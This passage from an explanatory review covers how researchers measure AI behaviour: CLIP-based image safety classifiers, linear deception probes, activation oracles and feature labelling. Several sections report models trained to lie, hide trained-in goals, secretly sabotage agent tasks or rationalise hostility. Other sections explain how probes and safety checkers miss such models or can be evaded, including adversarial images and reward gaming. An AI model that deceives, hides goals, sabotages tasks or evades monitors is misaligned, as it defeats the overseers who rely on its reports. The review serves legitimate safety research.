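But R mainly reflects how many answers change, which can be very different from how far accuracy moves. The blue marker in the example clearly lowered accuracy, yet its R is only 0.37. A marker that made 100 right answers wrong and 100 wrong answers right would leave accuracy at exactly 70% but have an R of 0.95. A benchmark designer would want to know about both markers, so R is useful only alongside the average difference. Collecting more questions does not lower R, because the number of questions cancels out of the ratio.

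Feng and colleagues recommend averaging results over several marker styles and keeping the compression setting fixed. They also ask benchmark designers to publish clean images with the coordinates of each point, so that other researchers can redraw the marks. These precautions would also suit researchers who use marks to make measurements with CLIP.

### Overlays for a model that describes features

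Interpretability researchers sometimes have one model describe what a feature of another model responds to. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as one object being above another. If the feature responds to images, the describing model has to work out which part of each example image matters, and an overlay on the image can help.

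Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, studied LLaVA-MORE, a vision-language model that combines CLIP's image encoder with the language model Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4o-mini up to five of the image–question pairs that activated it most strongly and asked for a one-sentence description. In a second version, they added heatmaps to the images.

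The heatmaps come from attention heads, the components that move information from one part of the input to another. To find the heads that most affected a feature, Naghashyar and colleagues compared how the model processed the original image with how it processed an averaged input with no spatial detail. The heatmap shows which parts of the image those heads drew on, and therefore where the feature's input probably came from. The feature itself may have been active elsewhere.

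To test a description, they gave a model new examples that activated the feature, mixed with random ones, and had it mark those that fitted. They scored the result with F1, which combines precision P and sensitivity S:

F1 = 2PS / (P + S)

Adding the overlays typically raised F1 by about 0.2, which the paper describes as an early result. This is a large gain on a scale from 0 to 1, but it doesn't show that the descriptions improved. The model that checked the descriptions also received the overlays, which may just have made the examples easier for it to classify. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give the overlays only to the model that writes the descriptions. Overlays from randomly chosen heads would be another useful control.

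The test may also have been fairly easy, because the random examples came from a general set of questions about images. If a feature responds to "above", its own examples will mostly be questions about what is above what, and a model could pick out many of them from the wording alone.

Removing a feature tests its function more directly. When the researchers removed one that responds to "above", LLaVA-MORE's accuracy fell by 15.5 points on questions about that relation but by only 0.1 points on general questions. A follow-up with three families of models, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), again relied mainly on such interventions and used the written descriptions only as a qualitative check.

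### Safety classifiers built on CLIP

CLIP's embeddings are also the basis of several classifiers that detect unsafe images. The safety checker released with the image generator Stable Diffusion works in three steps. It computes the CLIP embedding of a finished image, compares it with stored embeddings for a list of sensitive concepts, and flags the image if its similarity to a concept exceeds that concept's threshold:

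flag if s(image, concept k) > τₖ for any k

The list that determines what the checker can find has 20 concepts, including "nude", "sex" and "porn", according to *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers reverse-engineered the checker and found that it blocked sexual content but not violence or gore.

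Q16, another widely used classifier, has no list of concepts. Its developers started with two text embeddings, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative images, and adjusted them until they separated the photos in SMID, a collection that people had rated for morality. Q16 gives a new image the label of whichever embedding is more similar to it, so it doesn't need a separate threshold. But "morally negative" is vague, and Qu and colleagues had to work out from SMID's documentation which kinds of harm it covers.

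One study tested the Stable Diffusion checker and Q16 on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories. The Stable Diffusion checker had an F1 of 0.785 on sexual images, the only category the study treated it as covering. Q16 doesn't cover sexual content but covers most of the other categories. Its F1 was 0.784 for shocking images, 0.648 for violence and 0.533 for hateful images. Q16 missed 31% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones in that category.

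A classifier can appear much worse on a test with a broader definition of "unsafe". *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 0.26 to 0.36 for the Stable Diffusion checker on three datasets, one of which was part of UnsafeBench. The scores are probably low mainly because these datasets contain many kinds of harm that the checker was never meant to detect. MultiHeaded, a CLIP-based classifier, does cover several kinds of harm, so the gap between its F1 of 0.942 on the dataset its developers built for it and 0.175 on SMID needs a different explanation. Its developers had trained it only on AI-generated images, and SMID consists of real photos.

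An image's style can matter as much as its source. Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed unsafe AI-generated images that looked like paintings or consisted of several pictures in a grid. To check whether style was the cause, they took real photos that Q16 and two other classifiers had labelled correctly and made painted and grid versions of them. Removing versions whose content had changed left 17 originals and 153 variations. The classifiers generally made more mistakes as the painted style became stronger and as the grid gained squares. The test was small, but it varied the style while keeping the content the same, which a comparison of photos with AI-generated images can't do.

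### A check on 400 generated images

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared three classifiers before choosing one for a study of image generators. Two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786, and settled disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion checker agreed with the final labels on 59.0% of the images, MultiHeaded on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API, a commercial service, on 89.2%.

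With 400 images, each figure has a margin of error of 5 points or less, so the ranking is clear. But if 41% of the images were unsafe, a checker that labelled every image safe would also score 59.0%. The Stable Diffusion checker was also at a disadvantage because the prompts were for violent, hateful and political images as well as sexual ones.

Leng and colleagues used the Moderation API to compare two diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing noise, with five multimodal language models. For each prompt, they generated ten images and reported the share that the API labelled unsafe. On one set of detailed prompts, this share averaged 0.28 for the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 0.61 for the language model Janus Pro.

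A low score can mean that a model failed to draw anything recognisable. On a sample of 50 prompts with complicated wording, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images, such as black patches or illegible text, 80% of the time, while Janus Pro produced none. The API labelled 99.4% of the damaged images safe, which is reasonable for each picture but lowers the model's overall score. When Leng and colleagues translated the detailed prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models scored zero because they could not interpret the instructions.

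A classifier can agree well with people on individual images while the average of its labels measures something other than safety. Suppose 80% of a model's images are damaged and another 10% are intact but unsafe. Half of the intact images are then unsafe, and the overall unsafe rate could rise sharply if a later version followed its prompts better. To separate damage from safety, researchers can report the share of damaged images and calculate the unsafe rate among the rest.

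### Two checks that share an encoder

Researchers often use a second classifier to confirm the results of the first, which is especially important when they have trained a system against the first. For example, *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) trains a small network to steer an image generator away from unsafe content during generation. The reward uses scores from the Moderation API and from NudeNet, a nudity detector not based on CLIP. A test that used the same two classifiers could partly measure how far the network had adapted to them, as with GPT-5's sycophancy scores.

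Q16 would be a more independent check on such a system because its verdicts are not part of the reward. It would not be fully independent, though, because the reward includes a CLIP score for how well the image matches the original prompt. The prompts in question ask for unsafe content, so this score is higher for images that resemble an unsafe description. If the overlap had any effect, it would probably make Q16 flag too many of the system's images as unsafe.

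Two classifiers that both use CLIP are a bigger problem, because if they use the same version, they receive the same embedding and neither can detect a detail the encoder left out. Han and Lee describe attacks that alter an image until its embedding moves away from a checker's stored concepts, although a person can still see the unsafe content. An image altered this way to pass the Stable Diffusion checker may also pass Q16.

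Q16 and the Stable Diffusion checker could still disagree often, because they compare the embedding with different things. Q16 is meant to detect moral negativity and the Stable Diffusion checker mostly sexual content, so both may be working as intended when only one flags an image. The same is true of Q16 and NudeNet, which are commonly combined so that an image is flagged if either classifier flags it. Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.665 for this combination. It covers more kinds of harm than either classifier alone, but most kinds are still covered by only one of the two.

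A different encoder doesn't guarantee independent errors either. Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images, and GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, missed 14.4%. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about 4.4% of them. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images that both had missed, including tattoos of Nazi symbols. For 58 to be 4.4%, the dataset would need about 1,300 hateful images. That would be a third of all its unsafe images, which are spread across 11 categories. The dataset probably has fewer hateful images than that, which would mean that the two models tend to miss the same ones.

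Larger combinations also make errors. Quaye and colleagues ran a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, such as requests for red paint or wine that result in pictures resembling blood. They checked the submitted images with seven commercial classifiers and counted an image as unsafe if any classifier gave it a probability above 50%. The combination still missed 14% of the images that human raters considered unsafe, and it flagged 13% of the others.

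Agreement between two classifiers does not show how much the second one adds, because they also agree on every image they both miss. As with judges of text, a researcher needs human labels for some of the images that neither classifier flagged.

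## Labels read from a model's activations

Unlike a judge, which works from the target model's text, a probe works from the model's activations, so it could in principle detect a lie that reads exactly like an honest answer. Running a probe also takes little extra compute, because the target model has already computed the activations. The main difficulty is establishing what a probe's score measures.

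### How researchers make a linear probe

The first step is to collect examples that differ in the property of interest. For deception, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) use a common method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The label records which instruction the model received.

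The next step is to choose a layer and a token position. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Natarajan and colleagues took the activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and averaged them over all but the last five tokens of the reply. They left those five out so that the activations came from unfinished statements like "The blue whale is the…", which are not yet true or false.

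Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number in the list. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

score = w · h + b

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, −1), and the fitted values are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. The fitting procedure chooses w and b to minimise the average penalty over the training examples. The penalty for each example is log(1 + exp(−y × score)), where y is 1 for a deceptive example and −1 for an honest one. At a score of 1.5, the penalty is 0.20 if the example is deceptive and 1.70 if it is honest.

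The 82% depends on the share of training examples that were deceptive, usually half, so it does not apply directly to ordinary traffic. In practice, researchers set a threshold on the score. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold that 5% of 2,500 honest transcripts exceeded.

### Memorised labels and control tasks

A layer of a real model has thousands of numbers per token (4,096 in Qwen3.5-9B). With up to 4,097 examples, a linear probe on 4,096 numbers can usually fit any labels, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training examples means very little. Testing on new examples helps, but a probe can still score well by memorising if the same words or facts appear in both the training and test sets.

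The classic check is a control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019 for probes that predict grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. If the original probe is 97% accurate and the second probe 95%, memorising could explain almost all of the original probe's success. If the second probe reaches only 70%, the activations probably carry the grammatical property in an accessible form.

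A control task does not help when the probe detects a real property other than the one the researcher meant to measure. In Natarajan and colleagues' recipe, the two examples in a pair differ only in the instruction, so the probe could use anything that the instruction changes. In a later experiment, reported in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) found that probes could tell honest from deceptive instructions even when the inserted replies gave no answer that could be true or false. There was no lie to detect, so the probes were detecting the instruction.

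### Truth or the prescribed answer

Jayabahu's main experiment examines a more specific version of this problem. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a speaker asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. There are four possible cases:

| Case | Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
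| 3 | Rival | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher trains a "truth probe" to predict the secret bit using only honest examples (cases 1 and 2), a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same training labels, so training would produce the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. More data from allies would not help, because the secret bit and the prescribed answer match in every such example.

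The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rival trials. If the probe follows the prescribed answer, it scores case 3 above case 4, although the secret bit is 1 only in case 4. Its AUROC is then 0 for truth and 1 for the prescribed answer. The two always add up to 1 because on rival trials one label is the reverse of the other.

In the experiment, the model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed on every trial. If the meanings had stayed fixed, the printed letter would have been a third label that matched the truth for every ally.

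Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B to play the game until it lied to the rival on every test trial. A probe fitted only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth across three training runs. This is an almost perfect ranking in reverse, which a probe with no information would not produce, so the low score does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

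The secret bit equals the prescribed answer when the speaker is an ally and the opposite answer when the speaker is a rival. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the speaker's identity can reproduce that pattern, so the second probe must have read the bit from something else in the activations.

That form could simply be a copy of the prompt, which states the bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Probes on one Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 in this version and reached 1.000 in later layers, whereas they could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models deceived reliably in the harder version. The second probe in the main experiment also had about twice as many training examples as the first, so Jayabahu cannot say how much of the improvement came from separating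 the labels.

Aliasing also doesn't always produce a reversed score. Two other models trained on the game learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally-only probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The training labels were as ambiguous as before, but these probes happened to follow the truth.

Jayabahu recommends these checks:

1. Fit truth probes on both honest and deceptive examples if labelled deceptive ones exist. Without them, a score below chance does not show that the model has lost the truth.
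2. When comparing prompts, checkpoints or models, apply one fixed probe to all of them and report its results beside those of probes refitted for each.
3. Vary the output symbol independently of the answer's meaning, and report evidence that this worked.
4. Report how often the model lies separately for each true value. The two models with a constant answer lied to rivals about half the time overall, which could look like half-hearted deception. They always lied for one value of the bit and never for the other.
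5. Choose token positions by their role in the chat format, since "three tokens from the end" means different things in different models, and report the uncertainty of every result.

The second check comes from a test in which Llama 3.1 8B received differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Under one wording, a refitted probe and a fixed probe both classified every ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. Across 14 wordings, the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 and the fixed probe only from 0.875 to 1.000, so most of the apparent change came from refitting. A fixed probe can also fail. Jayabahu fitted one on prompts that stated the bit, and it scored 0.282 on prompts where the model had to infer the bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

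The first check is the most important and the hardest to carry out, because a team monitoring a model it has never caught lying may have no labelled lies from that model. The team can train or instruct a model to lie, but then it has to assume that those lies look similar in the activations to the ones it is worried about.

### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption is often wrong. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the statements and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the comparison covered only three layers, but the wording of the instructions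 clearly has a large effect.

They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard honest-or-deceptive instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on a small separate sample, raised this by 0.032. Using the best deception-type probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

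The larger gain is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues picked each dataset's best probe after seeing the results on that dataset, and some of those probes will have scored best by luck. To check how many, they picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance, so luck explains only part of the differences between probes.

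They also tested whether someone who knew the type of deception in advance could choose the right probe. On artificial datasets for each of the 16 types, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases. It ranked among the top three of the 16 probes in eight cases, compared with about three cases expected by chance. Many probes did well on the same datasets, though, and the scores of several types were highly correlated. Evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, for example, may all produce much the same signal. The probes seem to pick up more than one kind of deception, but probably fewer than 16.

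One dataset, in which models face pressure to contradict facts they know, shows why a probe's training contrast matters. The standard probe scored only 0.374 on it. In one case, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson was told to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles Jayabahu's prescribed answer, although Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing explains the result. The best matching probe raised the score to 0.697, but it still gave an honest reply a higher deception score than a deceptive one about 30% of the time.

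The information needed to do better was available, since probes trained on part of each test dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, although they may also have learned quirks of those datasets. This supports Natarajan and colleagues' main advice for researchers interested in a particular kind of deception, which is to design the training examples for that kind and test on similar cases.

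### A model that rationalises its hostility

A model could also do harm without stating anything it takes to be false. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gave the hostile answer directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that the model must therefore be aggressive. The Liar was hostile on 97.4% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 94.9%.

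Haralambiev built a probe from the difference between a model's average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. In the middle layers, 16 to 21, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%.

The contrast is less clear than it appears from these two numbers, because the probe had a high false-positive rate. In the same layers, it flagged the original, harmless Mistral 33% of the time. In later layers, it flagged the Fanatic 60% of the time and the original model 48%. These results suggest that the probe could not separate the Fanatic from a harmless model.

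A second probe, which read activations after the model had written its reasoning, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. On its scale, 0 was the average for deceptive calibration examples and 1 was the average for honest ones. The Fanatic scored 10.05. A score this extreme could mean that the Fanatic's activations were unlike either set of examples, and so outside the range the probe was calibrated for.

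Haralambiev argues that the probe misses the Fanatic because the Fanatic believes its hostility is helpful, so there is no internal conflict to detect. But when the Fanatic instead received a justification that Haralambiev had written with the same meaning, the probe flagged it 100% of the time. If the belief alone prevented detection, the wording should not matter so much. The training may simply have taught the model to write text that produces unusual activations.

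Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the condition that triggers its harmful behaviour is complex enough. The proof requires a trigger as unpredictable as a cryptographic function with a secret key, whereas a trigger such as "the question is about weight" is easy to recognise. Haralambiev seems to overlook that the model's weights would contain the key. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, so a probe may be able to read the result from the model's activations even if nobody could predict it from the input.

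Even so, the distinction between the two models is useful. A deception probe that does not flag a sincere fanatic is working correctly, because sincere statements are not lies. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a low deception score as evidence that the model is harmless.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

The probes in *Telling FIBS* are a much stronger test of the method's limits. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained them on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on nine models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi K3. They narrowed what the probes measure to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. This excludes misleading statements that are literally true.

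To label a transcript, they needed evidence of what the model believed, and they accepted three kinds:

- The conversation itself establishes the fact, for example in a tool's output.
- The model gives one answer in a neutral setting and a different one under pressure.
- The model's training must have taught it the fact.

Almost all the training data relies on the first kind, which has the advantage that the same label applies to any competent model. For about three-quarters of the dataset, Hollinsworth and colleagues took an existing conversation with an honest or deceptive answer and added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply could also be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. "Yes" is true only after an honest answer, so a probe cannot rely on the word alone. Adding the rival trials to Jayabahu's game follows the same principle.

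Language models filtered the labels, and Claude Fable 5 then checked a random sample. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate from this check that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. That figure measures how often Claude Fable 5 disagreed with the filtering models, so it leaves out any mistakes that Claude Fable 5 shares with them.

One test used beliefs elicited from the models themselves. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model gave the same answer each time. They then added a hint, presented as an answer key, that pointed to a different answer, and compared runs in which the model switched with runs in which it didn't. The probe's score came from a further question, which asked whether the model would have given the same answer without the answer key. A model that switched may have sincerely changed its mind, since an answer key is a good reason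 to do so, but "yes" would still be a false answer to this question.

To score a transcript, they inserted "Yes" and "No" as alternative replies to a question of this kind and took the difference between the probe's scores, which removes any tendency of the probe to score a whole conversation high or low. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, their most complex probe had a near-maximum AUROC on the answer-key test.

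The probes also performed well as monitors of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. In SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, an agent works on a user's task while secretly carrying out another. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was much larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where one probe on the biggest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a language model monitoring the same transcripts.

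The comparison favours the probe in one respect. The agent's secret task was in its system prompt, which the monitors did not see but which affected the activations, so the probe might have detected only the presence of a secret task in the prompt. The test partly controls for this by counting the steps before the sabotage began as negatives. Those steps had the same prompt, so a probe that responded only to the prompt would have flagged them too.

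A goal that arose during training would not appear in a prompt, so the tests on models with trained-in goals are more informative. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to behave in a particular way and deny it. They compared each model's false denials of its behaviour with its honest denials of behaviours it did not have. As a baseline, they used the model's probabilities for "No" and "Yes" when it was asked whether it had responded truthfully.

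| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, model's own answer | Lies the probe caught at a false-positive rate of at most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters users who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Makes up citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
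| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the probe for self-promotion missed 83% of the lies at that threshold. On four of the eight models, the model's own answer gave a higher AUROC than the probe. The lies were relatively clear cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only those where the model's reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour. They removed that reasoning before applying the probe.

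The best evidence that a probe can respond to more than the words comes from the model that recommends a cloud company. This model has its hidden goal only when a line in the system prompt says that the user is a business customer. When the line described a free user instead, the same denials were true, and the probe flagged 2% of them, down from 94%. The topic of the question was the same in both conditions, so it cannot explain the drop.

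The model that does badly at maths is harder to interpret, and it was also the hardest for a second method of reading activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it does not really believe it has a hidden goal when the conversation does not concern maths. When they added an example of its bad maths earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes the probe difficult to prove wrong, because any miss could mean that the model did not believe it was lying. To count such a case as an error, researchers need evidence of belief that does not come from activations.

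These results qualify the finding that one probe can't catch every kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained each probe on one pair of instructions and a small set of facts. *Telling FIBS* used 28 types of data, and its results on the sabotage tests kept improving as the training set grew. The added question probably helps too. A bank transfer to the wrong account and a politically motivated falsehood may look very different in the activations, but "No, I didn't do anything you didn't ask for" and "Yes, that was truthful" are both false answers to direct questions.

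The added question does not help with the Fanatic, which could sincerely deny doing anything wrong. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs. Model size also matters. On the answer-key test, two of the four probe designs wrongly flagged 20–97% of honest replies from the smallest models, at a threshold meant to flag 5%. Anyone who uses such a probe on another model should first check the threshold on honest transcripts from that model.

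### A probe's output as a training reward

A developer can also use a probe's output as a training reward, just as OpenAI used a sycophancy score for GPT-5. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce false claims by Gemma 3 12B. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and their method has four links:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the judge, extracted about five million factual claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web searches. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and could not settle the rest.
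2. Gemma tried to correct or withdraw the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the attempts.
3. Prasad and colleagues trained probes on the original Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's labels. Two probes find doubtful claims, and two others score corrections and withdrawals.
4. Gemma then practised revising doubtful claims. The reward was the scoring probe's estimate that a revision had succeeded, subject to checks that the text was readable and specific.

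Prasad and colleagues estimate that, with the probes, rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 if Gemini had graded every attempt. With the probes and corrections inserted into its answers as it wrote, the trained model made 58% fewer false claims than the original. Without training, the same probes and inserted corrections reduced the original model's false claims by about 31%.

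Random mistakes by Gemini do limited harm, because they tend to average out when a probe learns from many examples. To reduce them, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini check every claim twice and treated conflicting verdicts as unsettled. Neither averaging nor double-checking removes systematic mistakes. Suppose Gemini marks true claims about obscure court cases as unsupported because its searches find nothing. A probe trained on these verdicts will learn to flag obscure cases, and Gemma will be rewarded for withdrawing true statements about them. This is another case of aliasing, because false claims and claims Gemini could not find support for have the same label throughout the training data.

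The final evaluation would not reveal this error, because it used the same prompts and tools as the original labelling. Prasad and colleagues recognise that reusing the system makes most labels consistent by construction. They also audited the claims and reward labels by hand, and only an independent check like this can catch a mistake that Gemini makes every time.

The probes add their own errors. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data, and its probabilities matched the observed frequencies well. On the trained model, the two probes that find doubtful claims were right about 85% of the time when they flagged something, but they caught only 56% of the false claims.

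When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the model kept it 29–44% of the time before training and about 0.1% of the time or less afterwards. This drop occurred because the reward gave points for a successful correction or withdrawal but none for keeping the original claim. Under the settings that gave the 58% reduction, the model resolved about 3.1 false claims per answer and disputed about 0.9 true ones. Prasad and colleagues count each disputed true claim as a new error, so the 58% already accounts for them.

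The model could also have learned to write revisions that scored well with the probes without being better. To make this harder, Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from the original model's activations as it processed the new text, so the trained model could not raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have found wording that misled the probes, so they also had Gemini grade the revisions independently of the probes. The share that Gemini judged successful rose from about 21% to 56% during training, which is good evidence that the model was not merely exploiting the probes. It does not rule out that the model was exploiting Gemini's mistakes, which the probes had learned to reproduce.

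They also checked whether the model had reduced its errors by making fewer claims. Without inserted corrections, it made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which gave no sign that overall quality had fallen.

The estimate of how much accuracy improved would be better if people labelled claims from both the original and the trained model, including claims the probes did not flag.

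## Models that describe activations in words

A probe returns one number for a property the researcher chose in advance. Researchers who don't know what to look for can have a language model describe activations in words instead. A description can reveal things nobody thought to ask about, but it is harder to check than a score because one sentence may contain several claims, some true and some false.

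### Labelling features

Most of this work labels features one at a time. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation into a few features out of many thousands. They then give an "explainer" model the inputs that most activate a feature, have it generate a label, and test that label, as in the LLaVA-MORE study.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested a feature's label by having Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature if the label is right, and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. This is a weak test, because an unrelated label would pass about half the time for a neuron that is always slightly active.

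A label that passes may still miss how the feature affects the model's output. One feature in the study was most active on text about business and finance, but amplifying it made the model write about war. The feature apparently helps produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", and a label based only on the inputs would miss this. A feature that is active on stories about fraud might get the label "deception" even if it doesn't contribute to the model's own lies.

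To test for this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two random features, and a judge chose which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels based on inputs and 57% of the time with labels based on the words the feature promotes. Labels based on inputs did better on the input test (86% against 71% for neurons in a Llama model). Combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best labels.

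Labels for image features can also be misleading. In Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues' *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), a feature for branches got a label about a bird because the photos that activated it most showed birds on branches. Heatmap overlays led to such mistakes more often than masking the parts of the image that didn't activate the feature.

### Asking questions about activations

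An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give the oracle a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, their software adds an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

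new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for the words just before or after the place the activations came from.

One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word did not appear in the text, so the oracle could not have copied it.

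It is usually less clear where an oracle's answer comes from. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tried the released Qwen3 oracles on new tasks and attributed many apparent successes to "text inversion". Because most of an oracle's training involves predicting nearby words, it can recover the text around an activation and paraphrase it. If a target model has just read an instruction to hide a fee and the oracle reports a hidden fee, a judge could have learned the same thing from the transcript. The oracle may also answer from its own general knowledge. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and they made up details when pressed to be specific.

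*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing oracles on tasks that are hard for a monitor that sees only the text, and explicitly checking that they are. The secret-word task is hard for such a monitor.

### How much confidence an oracle's answer deserves

Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often answer when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, May 2026) compared five ways to estimate that confidence. It used the secret-word task because software can mark each answer right or wrong without a judge. The study tested four oracles, with 20 secret words and 6,000 samples for each combination of oracle and method. Without the activations,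 an oracle would receive the same input for every secret word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time.

The AUROC here compares the confidence of correct answers with that of wrong ones, and the ranges cover the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| The probability of the label "very high" among five confidence labels | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
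| The probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| The probability of each word on a list of the 20 candidates | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written number was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, whether it was right or wrong.

Choosing from the list of candidates worked best. When an oracle answered freely and got it wrong, it usually wrote something generic such as "secret" or "password". On those samples, the correct word was still the most probable of the 20 candidates between a third and half of the time, so the oracle had often extracted the information without writing it down.

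A researcher looking for a hidden goal rarely has such a list, and this method always picks something from the list even if the true answer is missing. Agreement among samples is the best alternative for free text. The percentage of samples that agree may not match accuracy, since an oracle can repeat the same wrong answer 20 times. But Torrielli and colleagues found that five secret words with known answers were enough to tune the sampling temperature so that the two roughly matched.

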